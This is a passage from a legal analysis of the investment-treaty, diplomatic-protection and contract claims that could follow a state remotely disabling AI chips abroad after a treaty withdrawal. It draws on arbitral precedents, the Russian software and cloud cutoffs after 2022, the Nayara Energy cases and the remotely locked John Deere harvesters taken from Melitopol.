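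### Links to State A that might be enough

If State C's company paid the vendor in advance for five years of licences, it could argue that its right to them is an investment in State A, where the vendor has to sign them. Many treaties define an investment broadly enough to include contractual rights with an economic value. In *Abaclat v. Argentina* (2011), a majority of the tribunal accepted that Italians who had bought Argentine bonds on foreign markets had invested in Argentina, because Argentina had the use of the money. But State C's company paid a private vendor for a product, and in *Global Trading v. Ukraine* (2010) a tribunal dismissed a claim by American poultry exporters, holding that ordinary sales contracts are not investments. The company would have a stronger claim if its money had built something lasting in State A, such as the vendor's licensing centre, and it had shared the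 risk.

A subsidiary in State A is a more promising link to that state. In *Grand River Enterprises Six Nations, Ltd. v. United States of America* (ICSID, 2011), the Canadian owners of the cigarette maker Grand River challenged US state laws on tobacco sales. The tribunal rejected jurisdiction over the claimants who only made cigarettes in Canada for export. It accepted jurisdiction over one man who owned a brand and a distribution business in the United States, although he lost on the merits. If State C's company has a subsidiary in State A that holds the licence contract and rents out the chips' computing power, the shutdown harms an investment in State A.

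The subsidiary would then have to show that State A's order relates to its business. The tribunal in *Methanex v. United States* read NAFTA as requiring a "legally significant connection" between the measure and the investor, so it is not enough that the measure affects the investor. An order that lists the subsidiary's contracts would meet that test more easily than a general ban on dealings with State B.

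Companies also risk losing their claim if they set up the subsidiary once a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, shortly before challenging Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes, and a tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights. Mealey's *Malaysian Entity's Banking Claims Against Bahrain Survive Preliminary Objections* (2026) reports that another tribunal found no abuse where a company had changed its domicile in the decade before its dispute with Bahrain. State B's 12 months' notice of withdrawal would warn every chip owner that a dispute was coming, so the position of a company that reorganized during that year would be closer to Philip Morris's.

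Some treaties also promise investors treatment as good as the host state gives investors from any other country. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that an investor can use such a promise to rely on an arbitration clause in another treaty, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different*, though tribunals remain divided. This could let State C's company take State A to arbitration even if the treaty between the two states doesn't provide for it, but the chips would still be outside State A.

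### A claim against State B

If States B and C have an investment treaty, the 40,000 chips meet the location requirement for a claim against State B. The company must also show that State B breached the treaty.

The clearest expropriation claim would arise from a rule like the one in the draft agreement on superintelligence, which requires a departing state to remove or ruin its own chip clusters. If State B's ministry ordered the company to destroy its chips under such a rule, the company would have a claim against State B. State B could defend the order by citing the AI treaty only if State C had also joined the treaty and so accepted the rule. Negotiators who want departing states to dismantle their chips should therefore decide in advance who will compensate foreign owners.

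A Danish court recently ruled on a similar loss under domestic law. In 2023 Denmark ordered the telecoms company TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment from its network on security grounds. A Copenhagen court awarded the company damages in June 2026 (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear removal*). The court accepted that the state could give the order but held that it could not make the company bear the whole cost (Ferra.ru, 2026, *Суд обязал Данию выплатить 12 млн долларов за демонтаж оборудования Huawei*). TDC NET had invested in good faith for years and effectively had to rebuild its network from scratch.

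State B would be much harder to hold responsible for less direct help, such as telling State A where the chips were. The company would have to show that this help caused its loss. It could also argue that State B should have blocked the disabling command, because investment treaties usually require the host state to protect investments. But that duty requires only reasonable care, so State B could meet it even if the command got through.

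### When a shutdown is an expropriation

If a tribunal did accept jurisdiction over State A, it would first have to decide whether the shutdown was an expropriation. State A has not taken title to any chips, so the owner would have to claim *indirect expropriation*, in which the owner keeps title but loses most of the property's value or use. Arbitrators generally look for a "substantial deprivation", a phrase that Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* quotes from earlier awards. They also consider how long the loss lasts, what the investor could reasonably expect, and whether the state was exercising its *police powers*, meaning its ordinary power to protect the public.

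The tribunal in *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000) put most weight on the owner's loss. An American company built a hazardous-waste landfill after Mexican federal officials assured it that it had the necessary permits, but the municipality refused a construction permit and the site never opened. The tribunal said that expropriation includes interference that deprives an owner of all or a significant part of the use or reasonably expected benefit of its property. It awarded the company about $16.7 million.

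Mexico also lost *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), whose facts closely resemble a licence lapse. A Spanish company had bought a landfill in northern Mexico that ran on one-year permits, and in 1998 the authorities refused to renew the permit. The tribunal found that the company's breaches of its permit were minor and that the authorities were mainly responding to local opposition. It considered whether the loss was out of proportion to the public aim and held that the refusal was an expropriation. Mexico could not defend itself by saying that the permit had expired, because the company had reasonably expected to operate the site long enough to recover its investment.

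State A would cite *Methanex* in response. California had banned a petrol additive that was polluting groundwater, and Methanex, a Canadian maker of one of its ingredients, claimed $970 million. In 2005, the tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation, adopted for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government has made specific commitments to the investor. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tribunal likewise upheld Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets as a proportionate health measure. The expropriation claim would have failed anyway, because the company's Uruguayan business kept too much of its value to count as expropriated.

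If State A halted State C's 40,000 chips for 30 days, the company would lose 1.6% of a five-year working life, which is far from substantial deprivation. Tribunals have reached different conclusions about longer interruptions. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), an export ban of about 16 months was not an expropriation, because it only delayed the investor's business. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), a seizure that lasted almost a year was an expropriation. Egypt's state hotel company had physically taken over the hotels and expelled the operator, whereas Canada had only banned exports.

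Permanent disablement would easily count as a substantial deprivation, since the owner would keep little but scrap. State A would have to rely on police powers, which would be difficult because destroying the chips looks disproportionate if a reversible halt would have stopped the dangerous training equally well. State A's order may also fail the *Methanex* condition that a measure be non-discriminatory if it stops chips in State B while identical chips doing identical work run in State A. State A could answer that inspectors can check its own chips but not State B's, which is a real difference.

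The outcome is hardest to predict when State A refuses indefinitely to renew the chips' licences. As in *Tecmed*, the owner can no longer use its property, but it may have agreed to a clause warning that licences would end if State B left the treaty. That warning would weaken any claim that the owner expected five years of use, though less so if State A stopped the chips for a reason the clause did not mention.

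### Fair and equitable treatment

Most investment treaties also require *fair and equitable treatment*. A claimant can win on this ground without having lost most of its property, so it is a more realistic claim for a 30-day stop. Tribunals ask whether the state treated the investor arbitrarily or in bad faith, and whether it frustrated the investor's reasonable expectations at the time it invested. The *Tecmed* tribunal required the host state to act consistently and with complete transparency, but later tribunals have usually required less.

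*A Crash Foretold* applies these tests to Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The article suggests that a reasonable investor could have foreseen this, because the law was already in force when Wingtech invested. In its view, the government did stretch the law's reference to war and similar emergencies. However, a mistaken use of domestic law breaches fair treatment only if the state blatantly disregards the law or acts in bad faith.

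Under these tests, a fair-treatment claim would be weak if it concerned a lapse that State A had announced 12 months earlier under published rules. A claim would be stronger if State A had sent the vendor a secret letter, given no reasons, and disabled one company's chips but not those of its competitors in the same building.

### Security exceptions

Some investment treaties contain an exception for essential security interests, and its exact wording can decide a case. In 2005 the Indian company Devas agreed to lease satellite capacity from Antrix, a company owned by the Indian state. The government had the deal annulled in 2011, saying it needed the spectrum for the armed forces and other public uses. Devas's foreign shareholders sued under two treaties. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a survey of investor claims by the law firm White & Case, reports that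 the *CC/Devas* tribunal found that security concerns accounted for 60% of the termination and reduced the damages, while the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the security defence.

India's treaty with Mauritius, applied in *CC/Devas*, exempted measures "directed to" protecting essential security interests, while its treaty with Germany, applied in *Deutsche Telekom*, exempted them only "to the extent necessary". State A would much prefer the Mauritian wording. If it disabled State C's chips partly because it feared a catastrophe and partly to keep its own AI companies ahead, a tribunal that followed *CC/Devas* could reduce the award by the share of the measure it attributed to security. That share might be hard to calculate, because a single shutdown can serve both motives at once, whereas the spectrum in *CC/Devas* could be divided between military and commercial users.

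Two pending disputes could clarify how far arbitrators will defer to governments on technology. In one, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is suing Sweden over rules that barred its equipment from 5G networks and required operators to remove it from existing networks by 2025. It claims 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million) for indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination. The tribunal heard the case from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list kept by the UN trade and development body, still showed the case as pending in August 2026. Huawei has a Swedish subsidiary, so it avoids the territorial problem that most chip owners would face.

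Wingtech's dispute is at an earlier stage. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 but has not revoked it (Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action*, 2026). Wingtech has announced that it will take the Netherlands to arbitration for more than $8 billion (NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover*, 2026). The treaty between China and the Netherlands has no security exception, so the Dutch government would have to plead necessity to excuse a breach, but there may not have been one. The Wolters Kluwer article doubts the expropriation claim because the government had not used its powers to block any decision. A Dutch court also stepped in soon after the minister (Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*), and Wingtech would find a court ruling harder to challenge than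 a minister's order. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its Chinese chief executive suspended (Chen and Wang's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands*, 2026).

### Countermeasures as a defence against investors

If State B left the AI treaty improperly and State A disabled the chips as a lawful countermeasure, meant to bring State B back into compliance, State B would have no valid claim. But the companies that own the chips did nothing wrong, and lawyers disagree about whether State A can also rely on the countermeasure defence against them.

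Three tribunals considered this after Mexico put a 20% tax on soft drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax ran from 2002 to the end of 2006 and affected American companies that sold corn syrup to Mexican bottlers. Mexico said the tax was a countermeasure against the United States, which it believed had broken NAFTA promises on Mexican sugar.

| Award | Can a state use a countermeasure against an investor? | Why Mexico lost |
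|---|---|---|
| *ADM* (2007) | Yes, because the treaty obligations run between states and investors only have the means to enforce them | The tax was not designed to make the United States comply, and it was disproportionate |
| *Corn Products* (2008) | No, because investors hold rights of their own | The defence was not available |
| *Cargill* (2009) | No, because the obligations concern investors and not only their state | The defence was not available |

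*Corn Products* and *Cargill* fit better with a system in which a company files the claim, controls it and keeps the money. The majority in ICSID's *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. The United Mexican States* (2007) can answer that states wrote the treaties and can end them without asking any investor. State A could use the countermeasures defence against State B's company only before a tribunal that follows *ADM*. The defence should fail against State C's company before any tribunal, because State A may direct countermeasures only at the wrongdoer, and State C has done nothing wrong.

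The sweetener cases also show that a state can seriously harm a business without expropriating it. Corn Products complained to its NAFTA tribunal that the tax had destroyed its market and forced it to close a plant. All three tribunals still rejected the expropriation claims because the companies kept control of their Mexican businesses, but they found that Mexico had discriminated against the companies.

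The awards also differed on losses outside Mexico. The *ADM* tribunal refused to compensate the claimants for syrup they would have made in the United States and exported. The *Cargill* tribunal awarded about $77 million, more than half of it for the American parent's lost sales to its Mexican subsidiary. The Court of Appeal for Ontario refused Mexico's request to set that part aside. State C's company would need the *Cargill* approach if it sued through a subsidiary in State A, because the chips and most of the losses are in State B.

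### What 40,000 chips are worth

Suppose State A permanently disables State C's 40,000 chips two years after the company bought them, and a tribunal orders full compensation. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips cost $1.2 billion. If the company writes them off evenly over five years, it deducts $240 million a year, which leaves a *book value* of $720 million after two years.

Book value is easy to check but is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay. A faster generation of chips could cut the resale price sharply, and a shortage could keep it high. Tribunals usually aim for fair market value, and for a profitable business they often estimate it by *discounted cash flow*, adding up future earnings and reducing them for risk and delay. For example, suppose customers would have rented the chips 70% of the time for three more years at $2 an hour, and each chip would have cost $0.60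 an hour to run whether or not it was in use. The chips would have earned about $280 million a year after running costs. At a discount rate of 15%, three years of those earnings are worth about $640 million.

| Method | Main assumption | Value of 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 each | $1.2 billion |
| Book value | Five-year life, two years gone | $720 million |
| Resale price | 40% or 80% of the purchase price | $480 million or $960 million |
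| Lost profits, low rent | $1.50 an hour | $360 million |
| Lost profits, middle rent | $2 an hour | $640 million |
| Lost profits, high rent | $3 an hour | $1.2 billion |

Doubling the rent from $1.50 to $3 more than triples the result, so the parties would argue mainly about future prices. Tribunals distrust such forecasts when a business has no record of earnings. Metalclad's landfill had never operated, so the tribunal awarded roughly what the company had spent on it. State C's company could support its forecast with two years of accounts. It could not claim both the chips' full value and all their lost profits, because a chip's value comes mainly from what it will earn.

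State A's strongest argument for paying less compensation is that the chips had on average only about 15 days of authorized use left, and that it could lawfully have stopped them soon afterwards if it had no duty to renew their licences. On the middle assumptions, 15 days of earnings come to about $12 million. The owner would reply that a state cannot make property worthless by its own policy and then compensate the owner at the reduced value. Tribunals accept this reply when the expropriation itself caused the loss of value. It is less convincing if the licence terms had always allowed State A to refuse renewal, since any buyer would have paid less for the chips for that reason.

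A 30-day halt would cost the company about $40 million in rent, less whatever it saved on electricity.

### Suing the vendor

Some owners would have a simpler claim against the vendor for breach of contract, which would not depend on where the chips are. But vendors' contracts usually limit liability, often to the fees the customer paid, and excuse the vendor if a change in the law prevents it from performing. A court in State A would almost certainly accept State A's order as such a change.

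State B's courts might hold the vendor liable even if it was obeying State A's law. Wingtech has sued Nexperia in China under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign restrictions on them. The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* explains that the court has no jurisdiction over the Dutch government but could order remedies against Nexperia's operations in China. Nexperia has sued Wingtech in the Netherlands, claiming $2 billion in damages (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). State B could pass a law similar to China's, and its courts could then seize the vendor's assets there, as Russian courts have done to some Western companies since 2022. The vendor would have to choose between breaking State A's law and losing its assets in State B. The vendor's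 other customers might also face lawsuits in several countries at once.

The owners could rarely sue State A itself in the courts of State B or State C, because states are immune from suit in foreign courts over acts of government. They would usually have to sue it in its own courts, which would apply State A's law.

### Claims by State C and State B

A government can also take up its company's claim as its own, which lawyers call *diplomatic protection*. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ held that Belgium could not sue Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders of a company incorporated in Canada. State C could therefore act for its company, but generally not if the chips belonged to a subsidiary incorporated in State B.

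The company must normally try State A's courts before State C can bring a claim on its behalf. The International Law Commission's 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection make an exception for people with no relevant connection to the state that harmed them, such as people injured at home by a passing foreign aircraft. State A would argue that a company that bought its chips and licences from State A's vendor had such a connection. State C would also have to show that State A broke an obligation owed to State C, and could probably rely only on a trade or friendship treaty.

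State B has a better claim, because a disabling command affects its own territory. It could ask a court to order State A to restart paused chips, or claim compensation for its company's loss if the chips were destroyed. On the same book-value assumptions, the company's 60,000 chips would be worth $1.08 billion. State B would need detailed evidence of the loss. In 2022 the ICJ awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the damage Uganda did there during the war, although Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

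State B's harder problem is finding a court. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. Fewer than half of UN members have given general consent to its jurisdiction, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has. The United States withdrew its consent in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it. If State A is one of the other four permanent members, State B needs a treaty that sends disputes to the court.

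The AI treaty might contain such a clause, but it would normally stop binding the two states when State B's withdrawal took effect. Colombia gave notice in November 2012 that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty on settling disputes. Nicaragua filed a case against it on 26 November 2013, one day before the notice period ended, and the ICJ ruled in 2016 that it had jurisdiction. State B could not easily do the same if State A waited until the 12-month notice period had ended to disable the chips, because there might be no breach to complain about until then. Negotiators could solve the problem by making the dispute clause last as long as the power to disable the chips.

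Even if State B won a judgment, it might not receive any money. After the ICJ ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

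## What followed the software and cloud cutoffs in Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western companies gradually withdrew software and cloud services from most of the Russian economy. The episode shows which claims customers and governments bring, and where, when foreign vendors stop serving a country. It cannot settle what State A may do to State B, because Russia had not left a technology treaty.

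### From refused sales to closed accounts

Oracle and Autodesk suspended their Russian business in the first days of March 2022, and SAP, the German maker of business-management software, stopped selling there. On 4 March Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company was "working in lockstep" with the American, British and EU governments, according to Interfax's *Microsoft suspends new sales in Russia* (2022). Sanctions already covered some customers, but no government had yet banned business software in general, so the companies chose most of this themselves. These early exits would be hard to attribute to a state, because a company can coordinate with governments without acting on their instructions.

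Existing customers lost their services much more slowly. Microsoft offered to extend the software licences of about a thousand Russian clients that were not under sanctions, according to a report in the newspaper Kommersant cited in Mind's *Microsoft offers russian companies to continue cooperation*. It stopped renewing licences only in August 2023. SAP supported customers until their maintenance contracts expired at the end of that year, because ending the contracts early would have brought penalties, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *SAP plans to discontinue support for Russian & Belarusian customers* (2023). Oracle withdrew more abruptly. The head of a Russian industry association, quoted in The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*, said that it left "along with prepaid licenses" and that distributors, integrators and end customers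 then sued one another.

Governments then made this gradual exit a legal duty. On 18 December 2023 the EU banned the supply of enterprise management, industrial design and manufacturing software to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023) gave vendors until 20 March 2024 to wind down older contracts and exempted services needed in public health emergencies. The United States followed on 12 June 2024 with a ban on IT consultancy and on support and cloud services for similar software, which took effect on 12 September (*Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office).

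In a letter citing the EU ban, Microsoft warned its customers that after 20 March 2024 they would lose the affected products and "any data stored in them" (BleepingComputer, 2024). SAP's local subsidiary told clients to export their data by the same date (KORUS Consulting's *AWS, Microsoft и SAP закрывают доступ к облачному ПО для российских компаний*, 2024). Microsoft then postponed its shutdown, and The Moscow Times (2024) reported that it began in mid-May. Private individuals kept their access.

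| What vendors did | Example | Who decided | Nearest equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused new sales | Microsoft and SAP, March 2022 | Mostly the companies | Embargo on new chips |
| Let contracts expire | SAP maintenance, end of 2023 | SAP, to avoid penalties | Lapse |
| Ended running services | Microsoft cloud subscriptions, spring 2024 | The EU, by a general ban | Revocation |

The desktop programs in Microsoft 365 come closest to a chip with a 30-day licence. They must check the subscription with Microsoft's servers at least once every 30 days, and without a valid subscription, users can read documents but not edit them. Unlike the buyer of a chip, the customer only rents the software.

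The rules on updates concern products that customers already had. The European Commission's *Software* (2024) explains that the EU ban covers updates because it is meant to deprive Russian buyers of the latest software. American export controls have covered updates to software sold earlier since 16 September 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024). But a program without updates usually keeps running, and neither rule requires vendors to disable installed copies. The Russian cutoffs are therefore useful precedents for lapse and to some extent for revocation, but they include no example of a government ordering a vendor to halt machines in another country by remote command.

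### Customers who wanted their money back

Russian customers sued mainly over services they had paid for and not received. In September 2021 Gazprombank, a large Russian bank, bought a year of technical support from Microsoft's main Russian subsidiary, Microsoft Rus, which stopped providing it in April 2022. The bank claimed 90.9 million rubles, about $1.14 million at the exchange rate used in *Microsoft exits Russian market as local subsidiary prepares for bankruptcy* (Artemchuk, 2025). In April 2025 a court awarded it $887,000 for unjust enrichment and $62,000 in interest (www1.ru, 2025).

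A claim for unjust enrichment does not depend on whether the sanctions were lawful, so a customer that has paid for twelve months and received about seven can ask for the rest of its money back. A chip owner in State B could do the same with licence fees paid in advance, but this would not compensate it for the value of the chips.

The reported legal claims are modest for a country where up to 90% of corporate and state customers had used Microsoft products. Claims against Microsoft Rus came to 34.7 million rubles in 2022, 170 million in 2023, 26.6 million in 2024 and 110 million in the first months of 2025, according to www1.ru, for a total of about 341 million rubles, or a little over $4 million. The plaintiffs included the state bank VTB, the steelmaker Severstal and the supermarket chain Lenta. SAP lost a similar case in October 2025, when a Moscow court ordered it to pay a Russian firm,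 ABC Consulting, 68.9 million rubles for cancelled cloud contracts (Leave Russia). By comparison, leaving Russia and Belarus cost SAP about 410 million euros in 2022 alone, according to Interfax's *SAP operating profit down 410 mln euro due to Russia, Belarus exit*.

Other lawsuits were against Russian customers. SAP's Russian office sold its unpaid customer bills, worth more than 2 billion rubles, to a debt collector called Legat. Legat then claimed 571.2 million rubles from Atomenergoprom, part of the state nuclear group Rosatom, according to rusbankrot.ru's *The Rosatom and T-Plus Structures Are Required to Pay*.

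Microsoft's Russian subsidiary, Microsoft Rus, filed for bankruptcy. On 14 April 2026 a Moscow court declared it bankrupt, with obligations of more than 1.5 billion rubles (Meduza's *Moscow court declares Microsoft’s Russian subsidiary bankrupt* (2026)). The court opened a sale of the subsidiary's assets to pay its creditors, who can collect only from those assets unless they can recover money from the parent company.

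### Russian judgments and the EU's bar on claims

Many contracts with foreign vendors require disputes to go to a foreign court or to arbitration. Russia had already added Articles 248.1 and 248.2 to its code of commercial procedure in 2020. The first lets Russian commercial courts hear disputes that involve sanctioned parties or arise from sanctions. They can do so even when the contract names another forum, if sanctions obstruct the Russian party's access to justice there. In 2021 the Russian Supreme Court held that the sanctions themselves are enough to show this obstruction, which made the condition easy to meet. The second article lets the courts forbid the other side to sue abroad, with a penalty for disobeying that can equal the whole sum in dispute.

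That penalty can be very effective against a company with assets in Russia. In 2024 the Italian bank UniCredit won an order from British courts requiring a Russian gas company to drop a Russian lawsuit and arbitrate in Paris. A Russian court then threatened the bank with a €250 million penalty, and in 2025 UniCredit had to ask the British courts to lift the order.

EU rules work in the opposite direction. Under Article 11 of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main set of trade sanctions against Russia, nobody may satisfy a Russian party's claim over a contract whose performance the sanctions have affected. Since December 2024 the regulation has also forbidden courts in member states to recognize or enforce judgments based on Article 248. A vendor that stopped because of a ban is well protected inside the EU, but one that left by choice before any ban covered its service may not be, because Article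 11 applies only if the sanctions affected the contract. State A could pass a similar rule for its chip vendor, but courts in State C would not have to follow it.

There are no public reports of a Russian customer collecting an award from a foreign software company outside Russia. The best-known attempt concerned Google, which in 2020 closed the YouTube account of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under Western sanctions. A Russian court ordered Google to restore the account and set a penalty that kept doubling. With similar rulings for other channels, the total had reached about two undecillion rubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros) by October 2024. Tsargrad and two other broadcasters tried to enforce their judgments in several countries, but in January 2025 the High Court in London ordered them to stop because their contracts with Google required them to sue in England.

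### Seized accounts and unlicensed software

Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022 after the Russian authorities seized its bank account and it could no longer pay its staff.

In March 2022 the economy ministry proposed lifting liability for using unlicensed software from countries that supported the sanctions. The proposal does not seem to have become a general law. The government did cut to zero the compensation that Russian companies owed patent holders from "unfriendly" states for certain unauthorized uses of their patents, and it legalized imports of many branded goods without the brand owner's consent.

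Such laws would be less useful to State B. Legalizing unlicensed software removes the legal risk of using cracked copies, which already exist for most office programs. If State B legalized the use of chips without a licence, its engineers would still have to defeat the licence check in the hardware, though the law could protect them from the vendor's lawsuits and let them sell their method to others.

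### What the governments said they were doing

The EU and American texts cite domestic powers and do not mention retorsion or countermeasures. The EU acted under its own treaties, and the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/2874* (2023) refers to Russia's war of aggression. President Biden's executive order relied on American emergency-powers legislation. The stated aims were practical, such as disrupting the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems (OFAC).

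This silence is unsurprising, since retorsion needs no excuse and the main promises to supply software were in trade agreements with security exceptions. At the WTO in March 2022, the EU, the United States and a group of allies said they would take any action they considered necessary to protect their essential security interests, closely following the wording of GATT's security exception. The EU's highest court had already accepted such a defence in 2017, after Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, challenged the original 2014 version of Regulation 833/2014 under the EU's partnership agreement with Russia. It held that the agreement's security clause covered the sanctions, even though the fighting in Ukraine did not directly touch EU territory.

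If the software bans had breached some other obligation, the acting governments could also have tried to defend them as countermeasures, because Russia's invasion broke a peremptory norm, though it is disputed whether states other than Ukraine could take them. State A could not make either argument against a state that has simply given notice and left an AI treaty, because there would be no war or prior wrong. This is the main reason to be cautious about applying the Russian experience to chips.

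Russia does not appear to have claimed that the software cutoffs were an armed attack or a use of force under Article 2(4). In March 2022 President Putin said the sanctions as a whole were akin to a declaration of war, but he added that it had not come to that. In diplomatic settings Russia usually calls them "unilateral coercive measures", which is closer to a complaint of intervention than of force.

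No state appears to have brought a case against another over the software cutoffs. Russia has used WTO procedures since the invasion, but its May 2025 complaint against the EU concerned a carbon charge on imports. A WTO complaint about software would have faced the security exception that Russia successfully invoked in 2019, and the other side could have pointed to a far more serious emergency than Russia did then. Russia's failure to sue is therefore only weak evidence that it thought the cutoffs lawful.

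Investors have brought claims over sanctions, but no publicly known claim concerns lost software. Mikhail Fridman, a Russian-Israeli businessman, is seeking about $16 billion from Luxembourg over his frozen assets there. A Russian company that has lost its Microsoft subscription has no comparable investment in the United States, so it faces the same territorial obstacle as State B's chip owners. In July 2025 the EU also moved to free its members from having to honour investment awards that arise from sanctions.

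### Nayara Energy and the Delhi High Court

On 18 July 2025 the EU put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Rosneft owns 49.13%. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other services. Nayara runs a refinery with a capacity of 400,000 barrels a day and about 7% of India's fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

The EU does not seem to have ordered Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence of a specific command. The EU's sanctions listing made it illegal for anyone subject to EU law to make funds or economic resources available to Nayara, and under Commission guidance, services can count as economic resources. Microsoft, which has European staff and subsidiaries, may have over-complied as a precaution. If State A banned providing "economic resources" to State B's AI companies,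 without mentioning chips, its chip vendor might likewise over-comply by disabling those companies' chips.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court for interim relief. Nobody appeared for Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, according to the order of 28 July in Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and the Indian government said that it did not recognize unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the services shortly before the next hearing and said that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The court then closed the case. Nayara described this as a ruling in its favour (WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025)), but Microsoft had already restored the services, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether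 the suspension was lawful.

Nayara's second lawsuit, against SAP India, was less successful. SAP India had stopped its support on 24 July, and in September Nayara asked the same court to order the company to resume it. Nayara's requests included SAP's "hardware keys", which it needed to install the software on new machines (Delhi High Court (2025)). SAP India said that its German parent controlled the service and that restoring it could breach EU sanctions, according to Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*. The judge refused urgent relief until SAP had filed a written reply, and the case was still pending in March 2026 (Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*).

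SAP's defence would fit a chip vendor well. State B's courts could order the vendor's local subsidiary to issue licences and fine it heavily for refusing, but the subsidiary cannot comply if the signing key is in State A. The wording of the contract could also matter. In another Indian case, described in Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a court held that foreign sanctions are not automatically enforceable in India, but it accepted a bank's refusal to serve a customer, partly because their contract required compliance with sanctions.

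### The stolen harvesters of Melitopol

The clearest case of machines being remotely disabled across a border involved farm equipment. In spring 2022 Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. When the new holders tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. According to CNN's source, the holders were looking for consultants in Russia who could bypass the lock.

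A signal from outside Russia stopped the harvesters on Russian territory. This is technically the same as reversible disablement, but the legal situation is very different. The law of armed conflict forbids pillage, so the soldiers and the people who received the machines had no right to use them, and the lock protected the dealer's property. There is also no sign that a government ordered the lock. In the running example, State A would be locking out the chips' lawful owners.

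The Melitopol case would be a better precedent if the vendor had leased the chips rather than sold them, and State B's government had seized them after leaving the treaty. The vendor would then be disabling its own stolen property, as the harvesters' lawful owner could. State A could openly support the vendor without claiming any right under the AI treaty, but this argument would justify disabling only the seized chips.
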